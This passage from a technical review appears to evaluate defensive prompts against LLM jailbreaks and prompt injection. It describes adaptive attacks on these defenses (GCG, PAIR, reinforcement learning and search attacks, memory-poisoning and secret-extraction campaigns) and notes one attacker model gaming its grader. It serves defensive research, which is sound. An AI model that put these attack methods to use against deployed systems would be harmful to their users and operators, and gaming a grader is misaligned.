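Zhou and colleagues also ran PAIR and GCG with the suffix in place, so that both could adapt to it. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%. On Llama-2, both stayed at 0%. With 100 behaviors, a difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance, and zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The researchers give no error bars, citing the cost of evaluation.

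This test was adaptive, but the attacker used the same two methods that RPO had trained against. GCG ran for 500 steps, and PAIR ran 30 parallel conversations of up to three turns each. Nobody redesigned an attack around the suffix or rewrote the handcrafted jailbreaks to get past it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the defense may lead to attacks that break it.

PAT did much worse once attackers knew the prefix. Mo and colleagues designed it for settings where the prefix stays hidden, and they call robustness to fully informed attackers an ideal rather than a practical goal. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. AutoDAN resembles GCG but adds a term to the loss that favors readable text. TAP is related to PAIR and explores several lines of attack at once.

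| Attack | Vicuna: no defense | Vicuna: prefix hidden | Vicuna: prefix known | Llama-2: no defense | Llama-2: prefix hidden | Llama-2: prefix known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% | 47% | 1% | 13% |

When the attacker knew the prefix, attacks succeeded on average about eleven times as often on Vicuna and twelve times as often on Llama-2 as when the prefix was hidden. Even then, they succeeded only about a third as often as with no defense. But a developer who had only the hidden-prefix results would have expected about 2% of attacks on Vicuna to succeed, when an attacker who knew the prefix could reach 25%.

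When the attacker knew the defense, PAIR succeeded 21% of the time against PAT and 20% against RPO on the Vicuna models. GCG succeeded 23% of the time against PAT and 1% against RPO. The tests used different versions of Vicuna and different judges, so these results don't establish that RPO is stronger. For GCG, Mo and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so harmless nonsense could count.

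### The cost to ordinary users

In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, the suffix did little harm to ordinary use. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Vicuna fell from 6.57 to 5.96, GPT-3.5 from 8.32 to 7.81, Llama-2 from 6.18 to 6.05 and GPT-4 from 9.32 to 9.20. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most two percentage points. PAT slightly raised the MT-Bench scores of the two open models, Vicuna and Llama-2, but lowered GPT-4's from 9.32 to 8.77.

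Zhou and colleagues suggest adding the suffix only to longer queries, because it harms short ones most and strong attacks tend to be long. But an attacker who discovers the length limit can look for an attack short enough to avoid the suffix.

A later test found far more damage. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, compared RPO and PAT with a defense of their own. They used 500 harmless requests chosen for sounding dangerous, such as a student asking for help after having "bombed" a test. Vicuna-13B answered 90.9% of them with no defense, 79.0% with PAT and only 11.8% with RPO. RPO also cut Vicuna's MMLU score from 54.7% to 26.0%, roughly the score from random guessing on four-option questions.

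In the same experiment, RPO cut the average attack success rate on Vicuna from 35.4% to 3.0%. Much of that drop must have occurred because the model had nearly stopped working. The contrast with Zhou and colleagues' MMLU result suggests that the two groups tested different suffixes. RPO's search is partly random, and its outcome also depends on the model and the training attacks. Because the objective has no benign term, nothing steers the search away from a suffix that ruins the model.

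### What the theorem guarantees

Zhou and colleagues claim that optimizing their objective is guaranteed to improve robustness, even on unseen instructions and attacks. To check this, give each answer a safety score from 0 to 1, with 1 fully safe, and call the attacker used in training τ and a different attacker at test time ζ. Four scores matter, each taken under the attacker's best attack:

- U(τ) and U(ζ), the undefended model's scores against each attacker
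- D(τ) and D(ζ), the defended model's scores against each attacker

For a known attacker, the gain is D(τ) − U(τ). According to Proposition 3.1 in the paper, this is never negative. That is true if the search can leave the prompt unchanged and finds the best option, but a greedy search over tokens can miss the best option. Obidov and colleagues found that plain harmful requests to the open model Deepseek-7B succeeded 34% of the time with RPO and 26% without it.

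For an unknown attacker ζ, the gain that matters is D(ζ) − U(ζ), the defended model's score against ζ minus the undefended model's score against ζ. Zhou and colleagues instead define it as D(τ) − U(ζ), where τ is the attacker used in training, so their definition leaves out the defended model's score against ζ.

Oddly, the defined gain can rise even when the suffix gives no protection against a stronger attacker. Suppose that for one instruction U(τ) is 0.6 and D(τ) is 0.9, so the gain against the training attacker is 0.3. If a stronger attacker lowers both the undefended score U(ζ) and the defended score D(ζ) to 0.2, the suffix makes no difference against that attacker, but the defined gain rises to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

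Proposition 3.3 has the same problem. In the printed formula, the gain against the unknown attacker is at least the gain against the training attacker plus the share of instructions on which the unknown attacker is stronger. That share cannot be negative, so a stronger attacker would improve the guarantee. This contradicts the more sensible conclusion in the surrounding text, that protection may degrade.

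The proof in the appendix does not support the formula either. It correctly rewrites the defined gain as

D(τ) − U(ζ) = [D(τ) − U(τ)] + [U(τ) − U(ζ)]

with each term summed over the instructions. It then replaces the last bracket with the share of instructions on which ζ is stronger, on the grounds that the bracket is at least as large. It need not be. If ζ lowers the score by 0.01 on each of 25 instructions, the bracket is 0.25 and the share is 1. If ζ is weaker on every instruction, the bracket is negative and the share is 0. The step does hold if every score is either 0 or 1 and ζ is never weaker than τ, but the gain still leaves out D(ζ).

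Theorem 3.4 extends the result to new instructions and makes the error larger. Its bound adds n × p, where n is the number of instructions and p is the probability that the new attacker is stronger on any one of them. With 25 instructions and p = 0.5, this adds 12.5. Subtracting the theorem's allowance for sampling error, about 0.24 at 95% confidence, leaves a guaranteed gain of more than 12 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The theorem treats the expected share of instructions on which the new attacker is stronger as n × p, when it is p.

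Lemma 3.2, which covers new instructions facing a known attacker, rests on a standard inequality for averages. But the formula lets the defender make a new choice for every instruction, while RPO uses one suffix for all of them. The inequality would apply to a single suffix if the researchers tested that suffix on instructions not used in the search. For the 25 instructions used in the search, the margin of error has to cover every suffix the search might have picked. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so covering all 20-token suffixes in the same way gives a margin of about 2, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

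If a suffix keeps the safety score at or above some level against every attack in a set, it also does so against any attacker limited to that set. This guarantee covers "weaker" attackers only if "weaker" means having fewer attacks available. An attacker who does worse against the undefended model may do better against the defended one, for instance by exploiting a quirk of the suffix. The guarantee doesn't extend to attacks outside the set, and RPO's search tries only a tiny part of any realistic set.

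### Why the computed worst case is too low

Whatever attack the simulated attacker finds, a better one may exist:

s(d, attack found) ≤ max over a of s(d, a)

The computed value is thus a lower bound on the real worst-case value, but a developer needs an upper bound. A weak attacker in the inner search makes the defense look better than it is.

The outer search makes this worse because it looks for prompts with low scores, and a prompt can score low either because it is robust or because the simulated attacker missed the best attack. Suppose a program compares 1,000 prompts, and the best attack against each one succeeds 90% of the time. For each prompt, the simulated attacker has a 99% chance of finding that attack. Otherwise it finds only one that succeeds 10% of the time. The chance that it misses the best attack on at least one of the 1,000 prompts is over 99.99%. The program will therefore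 almost certainly choose such a prompt and report a 10% attack success rate, although an attacker who finds the best attack will succeed 90% of the time.

A simulated attacker that is nearly always right can therefore still give a very misleading result. The remedy is to attack the finished prompt again with a fresh search, preferably using different methods and more computation. Zhou and colleagues' adaptive test does part of this by running GCG for 500 steps. During training, GCG ran for only a few iterations at a time, until it broke the suffix or reached a set limit on computation.

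### How alternating replies can cycle

A perfect simulated attacker would not be enough if the program only ever answers the latest attack. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. Here is the game with prompts and attacks in place of coins, where 1 means that the attack always succeeds:

| | Attack H | Attack T |
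|---|---|---|
| Prompt H | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt T | 0 | 1 |

If a developer starts with prompt H, the attacker's best reply is attack H. The developer's best answer to that is prompt T, the attacker's best reply is attack T, and the developer's best answer is prompt H again, so the cycle never ends. Every new prompt stops the last attack completely, so a developer who measures progress that way sees perfect results in every round. Whenever the developer stops, the prompt fails completely against the next attack.

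*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that adversarial training can cycle like this even for a very simple classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results to decide between two classes. The attacker can shift every feature by up to a fixed amount, say 0.5.

If a feature averages 0.2 in the positive class and −0.2 in the negative class, the classifier gives it a positive weight. The attacker then shifts the feature by 0.5 against the true class, so the positive class averages −0.3. Retrained on the shifted data, the classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker responds by shifting the original feature by 0.5 in the other direction, so the positive class averages 0.7 and retraining makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues show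 that with enough features like this and a strong enough penalty on large weights, training never converges.

Unlike matching pennies, this game has a good definite choice for the defender, which is to give such features no weight. Alternating replies miss this choice, but Balcan and colleagues found that a different procedure reaches it. For this classifier, a formula gives the attacker's best reply to any set of weights. The defender can put the formula into the objective and choose weights while accounting for how the attack will change with them, as the leader in a leader-follower game should. No such formula exists for attacks on a language model, so RPO and PAT have to alternate.

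As printed, RPO's algorithm overwrites each instruction with its newest attack and stores none of the old ones. PAT repeatedly updates a single attack string. In both methods, a change to the defensive prompt that stops the current attack could make an earlier one work again.

### Keeping a pool of past attacks

The obvious fix is to keep old attacks and choose the prompt that does best against all of them:

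min over d of max over a in the pool of s(d, a)

In the earlier example, attacks 1 and 2 succeed against prompt 1 at rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and against prompt 2 at rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the pool starts with only attack 1. The developer picks prompt 1, and the attacker replies with attack 2. With both attacks in the pool, prompt 1 has a worst case of 0.9 and prompt 2 has a worst case of 0.8, so the developer switches to prompt 2. The attacker's best reply is attack 1, which is already in the pool, so the search can stop. Prompt 2 is the leader-follower solution, with a worst case of 0.8. Without the pool, the developer would keep switching between the two prompts.

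In an older method, fictitious play, each side chooses its best reply to the other side's past moves, weighted by how often each was played. If the attacker in matching pennies has used attack H six times and attack T four times, the defender plays prompt T. George Brown proposed the method in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved the same year that in any finite game of pure opposition, the frequencies approach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, both approach one half. But the choices keep switching, so the last prompt played is no safer than earlier ones. To be safe, the defender has to use the mix, with a fresh random draw for each request.

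*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) developed the double oracle algorithm for problems such as planning a robot's path when an adversary decides where to place sensors. The algorithm keeps a pool of choices for each side. In each round, it finds the equilibrium of the small game between the two pools, then finds each side's best reply from all possible choices and adds it to that side's pool. When neither reply improves on the equilibrium, the algorithm has solved the full game. It must stop because the number of choices is finite and every round before the last adds a new one.

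It can take a very long time, though. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives an example in which two players each pick a whole number below some limit. The larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. The highest number allowed is unbeatable. But the best reply to a pool is never more than one above the largest number in it, so from a random start the number of rounds grows in proportion to the limit. For 20-bit numbers, the limit is about a million.

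A developer in a game like this would see steady progress, because each new prompt would beat every attack in the pool, but after 100 rounds the prompt could still be far from the best one. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice the method usually does well within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in enormous games. Nobody has shown whether attacks on prompts behave like those games or like the counting game.

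Attacks on prompts raise another difficulty, since both sides can find only approximate best replies. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) generalizes the double oracle algorithm to this situation by replacing exact replies with trained policies. Later methods based on this approach have played the video game StarCraft and a version of the board game Stratego well. But approximate replies make the stopping rule less reliable, because a search may find no new attack either when the pool is complete or when the search is too weak. According to the same paper, replies to equilibrium play may also fail to generalize to situations that equilibrium play never reaches, and an unusual attack could easily be one of these.

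### Evolving attacks and defenses in turn

*AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) applies a partial pool to a problem from a course at National Taiwan University, where a language model graded essays and students hid instructions in theirs to get full marks. The defensive prompt instructs the model to detect such injections. It is written in ordinary sentences, and the method needs no access to the model's internals. A language model reads examples of a prompt's failures, suggests changes and rewrites the prompt. The attacks evolve in the same way.

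The attacker and defender take turns for eight iterations. The attacker's program keeps a list of its strongest attacks and retests them against the newest defense, so an old attack can return if it works again. The defender then trains against only the best attack. Keeping the list gives some protection against cycling, but less than training against the whole list would.

Liu and colleagues trained on 50 essays written by a GPT model. They tested the defense on 143 student essays containing injections that had worked and 100 honest ones. They tested the evolved attacks against a separate, human-written detection prompt. The last column below shows the share of the possible increase in marks that the attacks achieved.

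| Iteration | Injected essays detected | Honest essays passed | Attack's share of possible gain in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 99% | 1% |
| 2 | 75% | 88% | 67% |
| 4 | 78% | 89% | 87% |
| 6 | 79% | 89% | 100% |
| 8 | 84% | 88% | 100% |

The handwritten prompt caught 64% of the injected essays and passed 91% of the honest ones, so AEGIS was clearly better at detection and slightly worse on honest work. Its detection rate rose by 67 percentage points in the first two iterations and by only 9 in the next six. The wording of the prompts partly explains these results. The first prompt asked in general terms whether the text stayed on topic. The fourth described subtle and conditional hints about marks and told the model to report an injection if in doubt, which will lead it to catch more injected essays but also flag more honest ones.

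Liu and colleagues also trained a defender against a fixed set of attacks. It overfitted to them and detected fewer of the real injections, which is good evidence that training against an adapting opponent works better. Removing the memory of past suggestions lowered detection by about 5%, and having each side optimize only one measure of success lowered the defense's performance by more than 10%.

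These results don't show how the final prompt would do against an attacker who adapts to it. The students wrote their essays before AEGIS existed, so the defense faced only static attacks, and the evolved attacks were tested against the handwritten prompt rather than AEGIS's own. Finding out whether the two sides were improving or repeating earlier strategies would require testing every iteration's attack against every iteration's defense. The final attack would be the most important to test, since it got full marks for every essay under the handwritten prompt.

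The evolved prompt's detection rate also depended heavily on the model. It detected 84% of injections on GPT-4.1-mini, the model it was evolved on. The same prompt detected 98% on Gemini-2.5-flash but only 15% on GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model.

### A different defense for each input

Obidov and colleagues argue that RPO and PAT are weak because they use the same text for every request. Their method, DDPO, computes a new defense for each input. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers. DDPO uses the layer where these numbers differ most between harmful and harmless requests, which was between 62% and 81% of the way through the five models tested. A small added network takes the numbers for the request's last token at that layer and produces a new list, which DDPO inserts as if it were one more token. The remaining layers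 then process it along with the request. Training changes only the small network, with the aim of making the model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

The result is not an ordinary prompt, and only someone with access to the model's internals can use it. Obidov and colleagues compared it with RPO, PAT and a static version of DDPO that inserts the same numbers for every request. The table gives the average success rate of nine kinds of attack, each tested with 230 harmful requests.

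| Model | No defense | PAT | RPO | Static version of DDPO | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 12.3% | 0.8% |
| Deepseek-7B | 59.5% | 62.1% | 58.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4% | 21.3% | 3.0% | 47.2% | 0.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| Openchat-3.5 | 71.2% | 69.3% | 71.4% | 79.3% | 1.0% |

RPO and PAT did almost nothing for Deepseek and Openchat, the two models that attacks broke most easily. That fits Zhou and colleagues' view that a suffix mainly strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse. The static version of DDPO had the same training data and used the same layer, yet it did worse than no defense on three models, so most of DDPO's success comes from adjusting to the input. DDPO also answered 93% to 98% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous.

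DDPO is still a pure commitment, because its small network is a deterministic rule. An attacker who knows this rule can search for a harmful request that looks harmless at the chosen layer. Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights, but they do not report an attack optimized against DDPO itself. The attack success rates they report, around 1%, are comparable to those for PAT before Mo and colleagues let the attacker see its prefix.

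## What happened when attackers optimized against known prompts

Research on image classifiers had already shown that weak tests can make a defense look stronger than it is. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defenses against this, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that many defenses merely hid the gradients that attackers used to guide their search, so the standard attack failed even though the weakness remained. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke a later group of defenses by designing an attack for each one.

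*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues including Carlini and Tramèr, argues that tests of language model defenses are now worse than tests of image defenses were a decade ago, partly because researchers who do search for attacks usually choose a generic method with a small budget. It also notes that algorithms that need little compute find attacks on image classifiers far better than people do, but skilled people still outdo algorithms at attacking language models. A convincing test of a prompt therefore needs both algorithms and skilled people.

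### A general attack loop

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, including three defensive prompts: spotlighting, sandwiching and the RPO suffix. Every attack used one of four versions of the same loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates how it produces the next ones.

Their gradient attack was GCG, the token-by-token search, which they used only against RPO.

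For the reinforcement learning attack, the researchers started with a language model that had no safety training. In each session, this attacker model wrote an attack, received the target's answer and a score, and tried again, up to five times. Training then adjusted the attacker model's weights so that it produced more attacks like those that scored well. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each target and gave the attacker model the methods section of the paper that described the defense.

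The search attack keeps a pool of past attempts, sorted by length and variety so that one style doesn't take over. In each iteration, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads some of these attempts and the target's responses, then writes eight new versions. Another model rates the results from 1 to 10. These ratings guide the search before any attack has worked, when a record of only success or failure would leave it close to random guessing. The researchers allowed 800 queries per scenario.

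More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised the injections. The organizers did not tell them whether a defense was in place.

### Spotlighting and sandwiching

Nasr and colleagues tested these two prompts on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools, such as email and Slack, while an attacker plants instructions in the tools' output. They used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. The static attack was a fixed template that comes with the benchmark. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to resist injections. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success and leaves out scenarios where the search failed.

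| Model | Defensive prompt | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Sandwiching | 25% | 100% | 17 |
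| Meta SecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Sandwiching | 4% | 99% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |

The researchers summarize these results as attack success rising from as low as 1% under static attacks to above 95% under adaptive ones. The 1% is for spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, where the static attack worked only 5% of the time even without a defensive prompt. On ordinary Llama, spotlighting lowered the static rate only from 35% to 28%. The static test greatly overstated the safety of SecAlign with spotlighting, but most of that apparent safety came from the model's training rather than the prompt.

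GPT-5 Mini is an exception. Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate on it from 75% to 47%, a difference of about 22 of the 80 scenarios. The choice of scenarios would not easily explain a drop that large, but the researchers ran only one search per scenario and report that results varied a lot between runs. They expect that running several searches in parallel would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. Sandwiching reduced the success rate from 75% to 69%, which could easily be chance.

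The prompts mostly did little harm to ordinary work. The main exception was spotlighting on Llama 3.3. It cut the share of user tasks completed by almost a third, from 57% to 39%, while improving defense against the search attack by one percentage point.

Contestants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. The organizers ran each scenario with and without the defensive prompt. The share of submissions that succeeded was higher with spotlighting in four of six model settings and lower in the other two. It rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. These figures are a poor measure of the prompt's effect because each defense faced only one pair of tasks, contestants differed in skill, and anyone who had beaten one version could reuse their text on the other.

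The contest is better evidence on the limits of automated testing. Each of the 29 scenarios, which covered several kinds of defense, was beaten by at least one person. The search attack beat 69% of them, and the best contestant who tried all 29 beat 75%. A developer who relied on the search alone would have judged nearly a third of these systems safe. The comparison favors the human attackers, though, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search had one run.

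### Why the 2024 test of RPO missed its weakness

Zhou and colleagues also let attackers optimize against their defensive suffix, and no attack succeeded more than 20% of the time. A year later, Nasr and colleagues reached attack success rates of 98% with reinforcement learning and 96% with GCG.

| | 2024 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Attack methods | PAIR and GCG | Reinforcement learning and GCG |
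| Effort per behavior | PAIR: up to 90 attempts; GCG: 500 steps | Reinforcement learning: at least 160 attempts; GCG: not given |
| Target models | Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B | Not given |
| Behaviors | 100 from JailbreakBench | From HarmBench |
| Check for success | Llama Guard, a classifier | HarmBench's protocol and a manual check |
| Success without the suffix | 2% to 82% | Not given |
| Success with the suffix | 0% to 20% | 96% to 98% |

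The 2024 test on Llama-2 was unlikely to reveal a weakness in the suffix, because PAIR and GCG almost never worked on that model even without it.

The results on Vicuna are harder to explain, because both attacks often worked on it without the suffix. For PAIR, the kind of attack probably matters most. PAIR could make up to 90 attempts per behavior, not far below the 160 in the reinforcement learning attack. But PAIR carries nothing over from one conversation to another, whereas reinforcement learning stores what worked in the attacker model's weights. That attacker model also had a description of RPO. One of its successful attacks presented the request as material for a piece of fiction, a much older trick that the suffix evidently did not block.

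The type of attack can't explain the GCG results, since both groups used the same method. When Zhou and colleagues ran GCG on HarmBench against Vicuna with no defensive suffix, it succeeded only 65.6% of the time. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with the suffix in place, so their search was stronger, their target model was weaker, or the two groups counted success differently. The published details don't show which. A manual check makes it unlikely that the classifier scored failed attacks as successes, which is a real danger in this kind of work. When Nasr and colleagues attacked another defense, their attacker model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase until the target echoed it.

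The undefended success rate is missing, but it can't exceed 100%, so the suffix lowered the final rate by at most 2 percentage points against reinforcement learning and 4 against GCG. The suffix may still have made successful attacks take longer to find, but the reported results don't include the number of queries for RPO.

Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training has given image classifiers meaningful robustness only when developers optimized new attacks inside the training loop, and only against the kind of attack used in training. RPO also generates attacks inside its training loop, but its methods are much less reliable for text than gradient attacks are for images.

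### Hundreds of rounds against a secret

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, and say they did not aim to measure how hard it was to break. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measured how long several prompts lasted. Six of its seven authors work for Swept AI, a company that tests AI systems for security problems, and the paper recommends the company's tools, so these six have a commercial interest in finding that prompts fail.

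In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro received a developer's prompt containing three secrets, including an access token, with its built-in safety filters turned off. A second copy of Gemini attacked it through the normal chat interface. In each round, the attacker sent ten messages, kept the five best and wrote new ones using a library of more than 40 strategies. Each secret in a response scored 0.30, the bot's name scored 0.10, and each long phrase copied from the prompt scored 0.05. A defense counted as broken at 0.90, the score for all three secrets. Without a defense, the model reached that threshold almost immediately.

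| Defensive prompt | Rounds until broken | Attack messages |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against revealing credentials | 49 | 490 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Labels giving the developer's text priority over the user's | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both the start and end of the developer's prompt | 277 | 2,770 |

In every campaign, the score stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.90 or more in a single round, so a low score did not indicate how close a prompt was to breaking. None of these prompts had broken after 25 rounds, and a developer who stopped testing then could have shipped any of them.

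Each prompt in the table went through only one long campaign, so the ranking means little. If all four prompts were equally strong, with the same small chance of breaking in every round, the longest-lasting would still outlast the shortest by a factor of at least 277/49, or about 5.7, roughly 70% of the time. The evidence that having a prompt is better than having none is more convincing, because all four prompts lasted much longer than the undefended model.

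The researchers also combined all the prompts with a filter on the user's messages, which alone had lasted only 39 rounds. Over 500 rounds, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The highest score was 0.10, and one complete secret would have scored 0.30, so no response contained one. Deep and colleagues write that every defense relying on the model eventually broke, but by their own threshold, this combination did not. It is the strongest result for prompts in their study. But 5,000 attacks is less than twice the number that the longest-lasting single prompt withstood, and the filter may account for some of the improvement.

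The choice of model may matter as much as the prompt. With default safety settings but no defensive prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave up everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its peak score of 0.90. In this comparison each model attacked a copy of itself, so the 300 rounds could also mean that Claude is a weak or reluctant attacker.

### Hardened prompts in 2026

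Huang and Deng (2026) studied a much narrower task in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. A program called a solver decides whether a logical formula can be true and supplies a proof that other software can check. A language model then reports the result to the user. The attacker can't change the solver's verdict but can plant a false note beside it or inside the formula to try to make the model tell the user the opposite.

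The researchers tested five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Their hardened prompt instructed each model to treat formulas and notes as untrusted, treat the solver's verdict as authoritative, and ignore embedded instructions. It reduced the average success rate of four static attacks from 61% to 14%. The researchers then wrote two attacks by hand against the hardened prompt. In one, they argued that the warning didn't apply to this case, and in the other, they claimed the authority to override it.

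| Attack | Without the hardened prompt | With the hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Four static attacks, average | 61% | 14% |
| Adaptive: dismisses the warning | 64% | 43% |
| Adaptive: claims authority | 75% | 22% |

Attackers who knew about the hardened prompt would do best by dismissing its warning, which succeeded 43% of the time. Without the prompt, they would do best by claiming authority, which succeeded 75% of the time. The prompt therefore still cut the best attack's success rate by more than two-fifths. Against the hardened prompt, claiming authority did hardly better than the static notes, which worked 17% and 18% of the time, so writing an attack for a particular defense doesn't guarantee a good one. Since the researchers tried only two adaptive attacks and used no automated search, 43% is best read as a lower bound on the worst-case success rate.

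The averages also combine results that differ widely between models. Hardening cut the success rate of the static attacks from 28% to 1% on Qwen-2.5-14B, but only from 91% to 26% on gpt-oss-20B.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested larger and newer models. Many assistants store facts about a user for later conversations. In the paper's attack, text hidden in a document makes the assistant save a false memory, such as a preference for a certain brand, which can affect its advice weeks later.

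One of their defenses was a plain written rule against saving memories based only on a document's contents. Another was a longer suffix produced with GEPA, a method in which a language model reads records of a prompt's failures and rewrites the prompt. The researchers first optimized the suffix against a weak attack, and the best version behaved correctly in about 22 of 24 test cases. On a harder set of cases with a stronger attack, the same suffix got only 6 of 24 right. They optimized it again, and the new version got all 24 right.

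The researchers then tested the finished GEPA suffix on 100 unseen cases, using an attack they had optimized against a defended model. With the plain rule, 86% of attacks on GPT-5.4 led it to save a memory, compared with 1% with the suffix. On Kimi-K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, the rate fell from 94% to 38%. They had optimized the suffix on Kimi-K2.5 and one other model, so a change of model can't explain why it was less effective on Kimi-K2.5.

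The main evaluation used 500 documents and six models. In cells with two figures, the first is the success of the original attack and the second is that of the adaptive attack.

| Model | No defensive prompt | Plain rule | GEPA suffix | Plain rule and delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8%, 93.2% | 0.0%, 2.6% | 16.0%, 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6%, 90.4% | 1.2%, 15.2% | 1.8%, 2.6% |
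| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0%, 6.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6%, 98.8% | 6.2%, 64.6% | 3.4%, 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4%, 96.6% | 0.4%, 25.2% | 68.2%, 56.4% |

The same plain rule stopped every attack on Gemini and almost none on GPT-5.4, so a prompt's effectiveness depends on the model. The GEPA suffix did well on four models even against the adaptive attack, but on Kimi the attack's success rate rose from about 6% to at least 65% after it adapted. A developer who tested only the original attack would have underestimated the risk on Kimi.

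The good results are weaker evidence than they look because Pulipaka and colleagues developed the adaptive attack on a stand-in model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and didn't tune it to any of the six targets. In several cases it succeeded less often than the original attack, for example 56.4% of the time compared with 68.2% on DeepSeek. An attacker's best response can never do worse than the original attack, since the attacker could always reuse the original. The 0% success rates on Claude and Gemini therefore show only that these prompts withstood an attack optimized on another model.

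The plain rule and the GEPA suffix did little harm to the memory feature. The assistants saved a memory in 839 of 840 tests in which users directly asked them to remember something. These requests came without documents, so the tests don't measure whether the prompts stop a user from saving a fact from a document.

Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions while testing its own models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that many defenses that did well on a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to those attacks. They optimized each injection on made-up private data and tested it on different data, because a real attacker doesn't know in advance what is in a victim's mailbox. Seven of these researchers also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, so the two papers are not fully independent. Deep and colleagues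 cite a separate group, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), for the same finding about defenses for agents.

Shi and colleagues also report that more capable models are sometimes easier to attack because they follow instructions better, including planted ones. It is therefore risky to assume that newer models will resist attacks better than older ones. GPT-5.5 was newer than any model in the October 2025 study, yet it saved almost every false memory when it had no defensive prompt.

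### Why a fixed rule outside the model can hold

Deep and colleagues also tested an output filter, ordinary code that blocks any response containing a piece of the developer's prompt. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, whether the filter was used alone or with all the other defenses, although the six runs they describe would total 30,000 attacks. The filter is as fixed as any defensive prompt, and the attacker had as long to adapt to it as to the prompts.

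The filter can hold because the attacker's words reach it only through the model's response. An attacker may persuade the model to reveal a password, but can't persuade a program that compares strings to let it through. For a defense like this, a developer can find the worst case by reasoning instead of searching. If the code blocks every output that would count as a success, then

s(d, a) = 0 for every attack a

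whatever the model does. Attacks on a prompt, by contrast, can only show that its worst-case value is at least some number.

However, the zero in this experiment was almost guaranteed, because the filter and the program that scored leaks both looked for pieces of the prompt in the response. If the model had spelled a password backwards or translated it into a code, both would have missed it. The result shows only that the filter catches exact copies, and an attacker who knows about the filter would ask for an altered one. The safest fix, which Deep and colleagues also recommend, is to keep secrets out of the prompt where possible.

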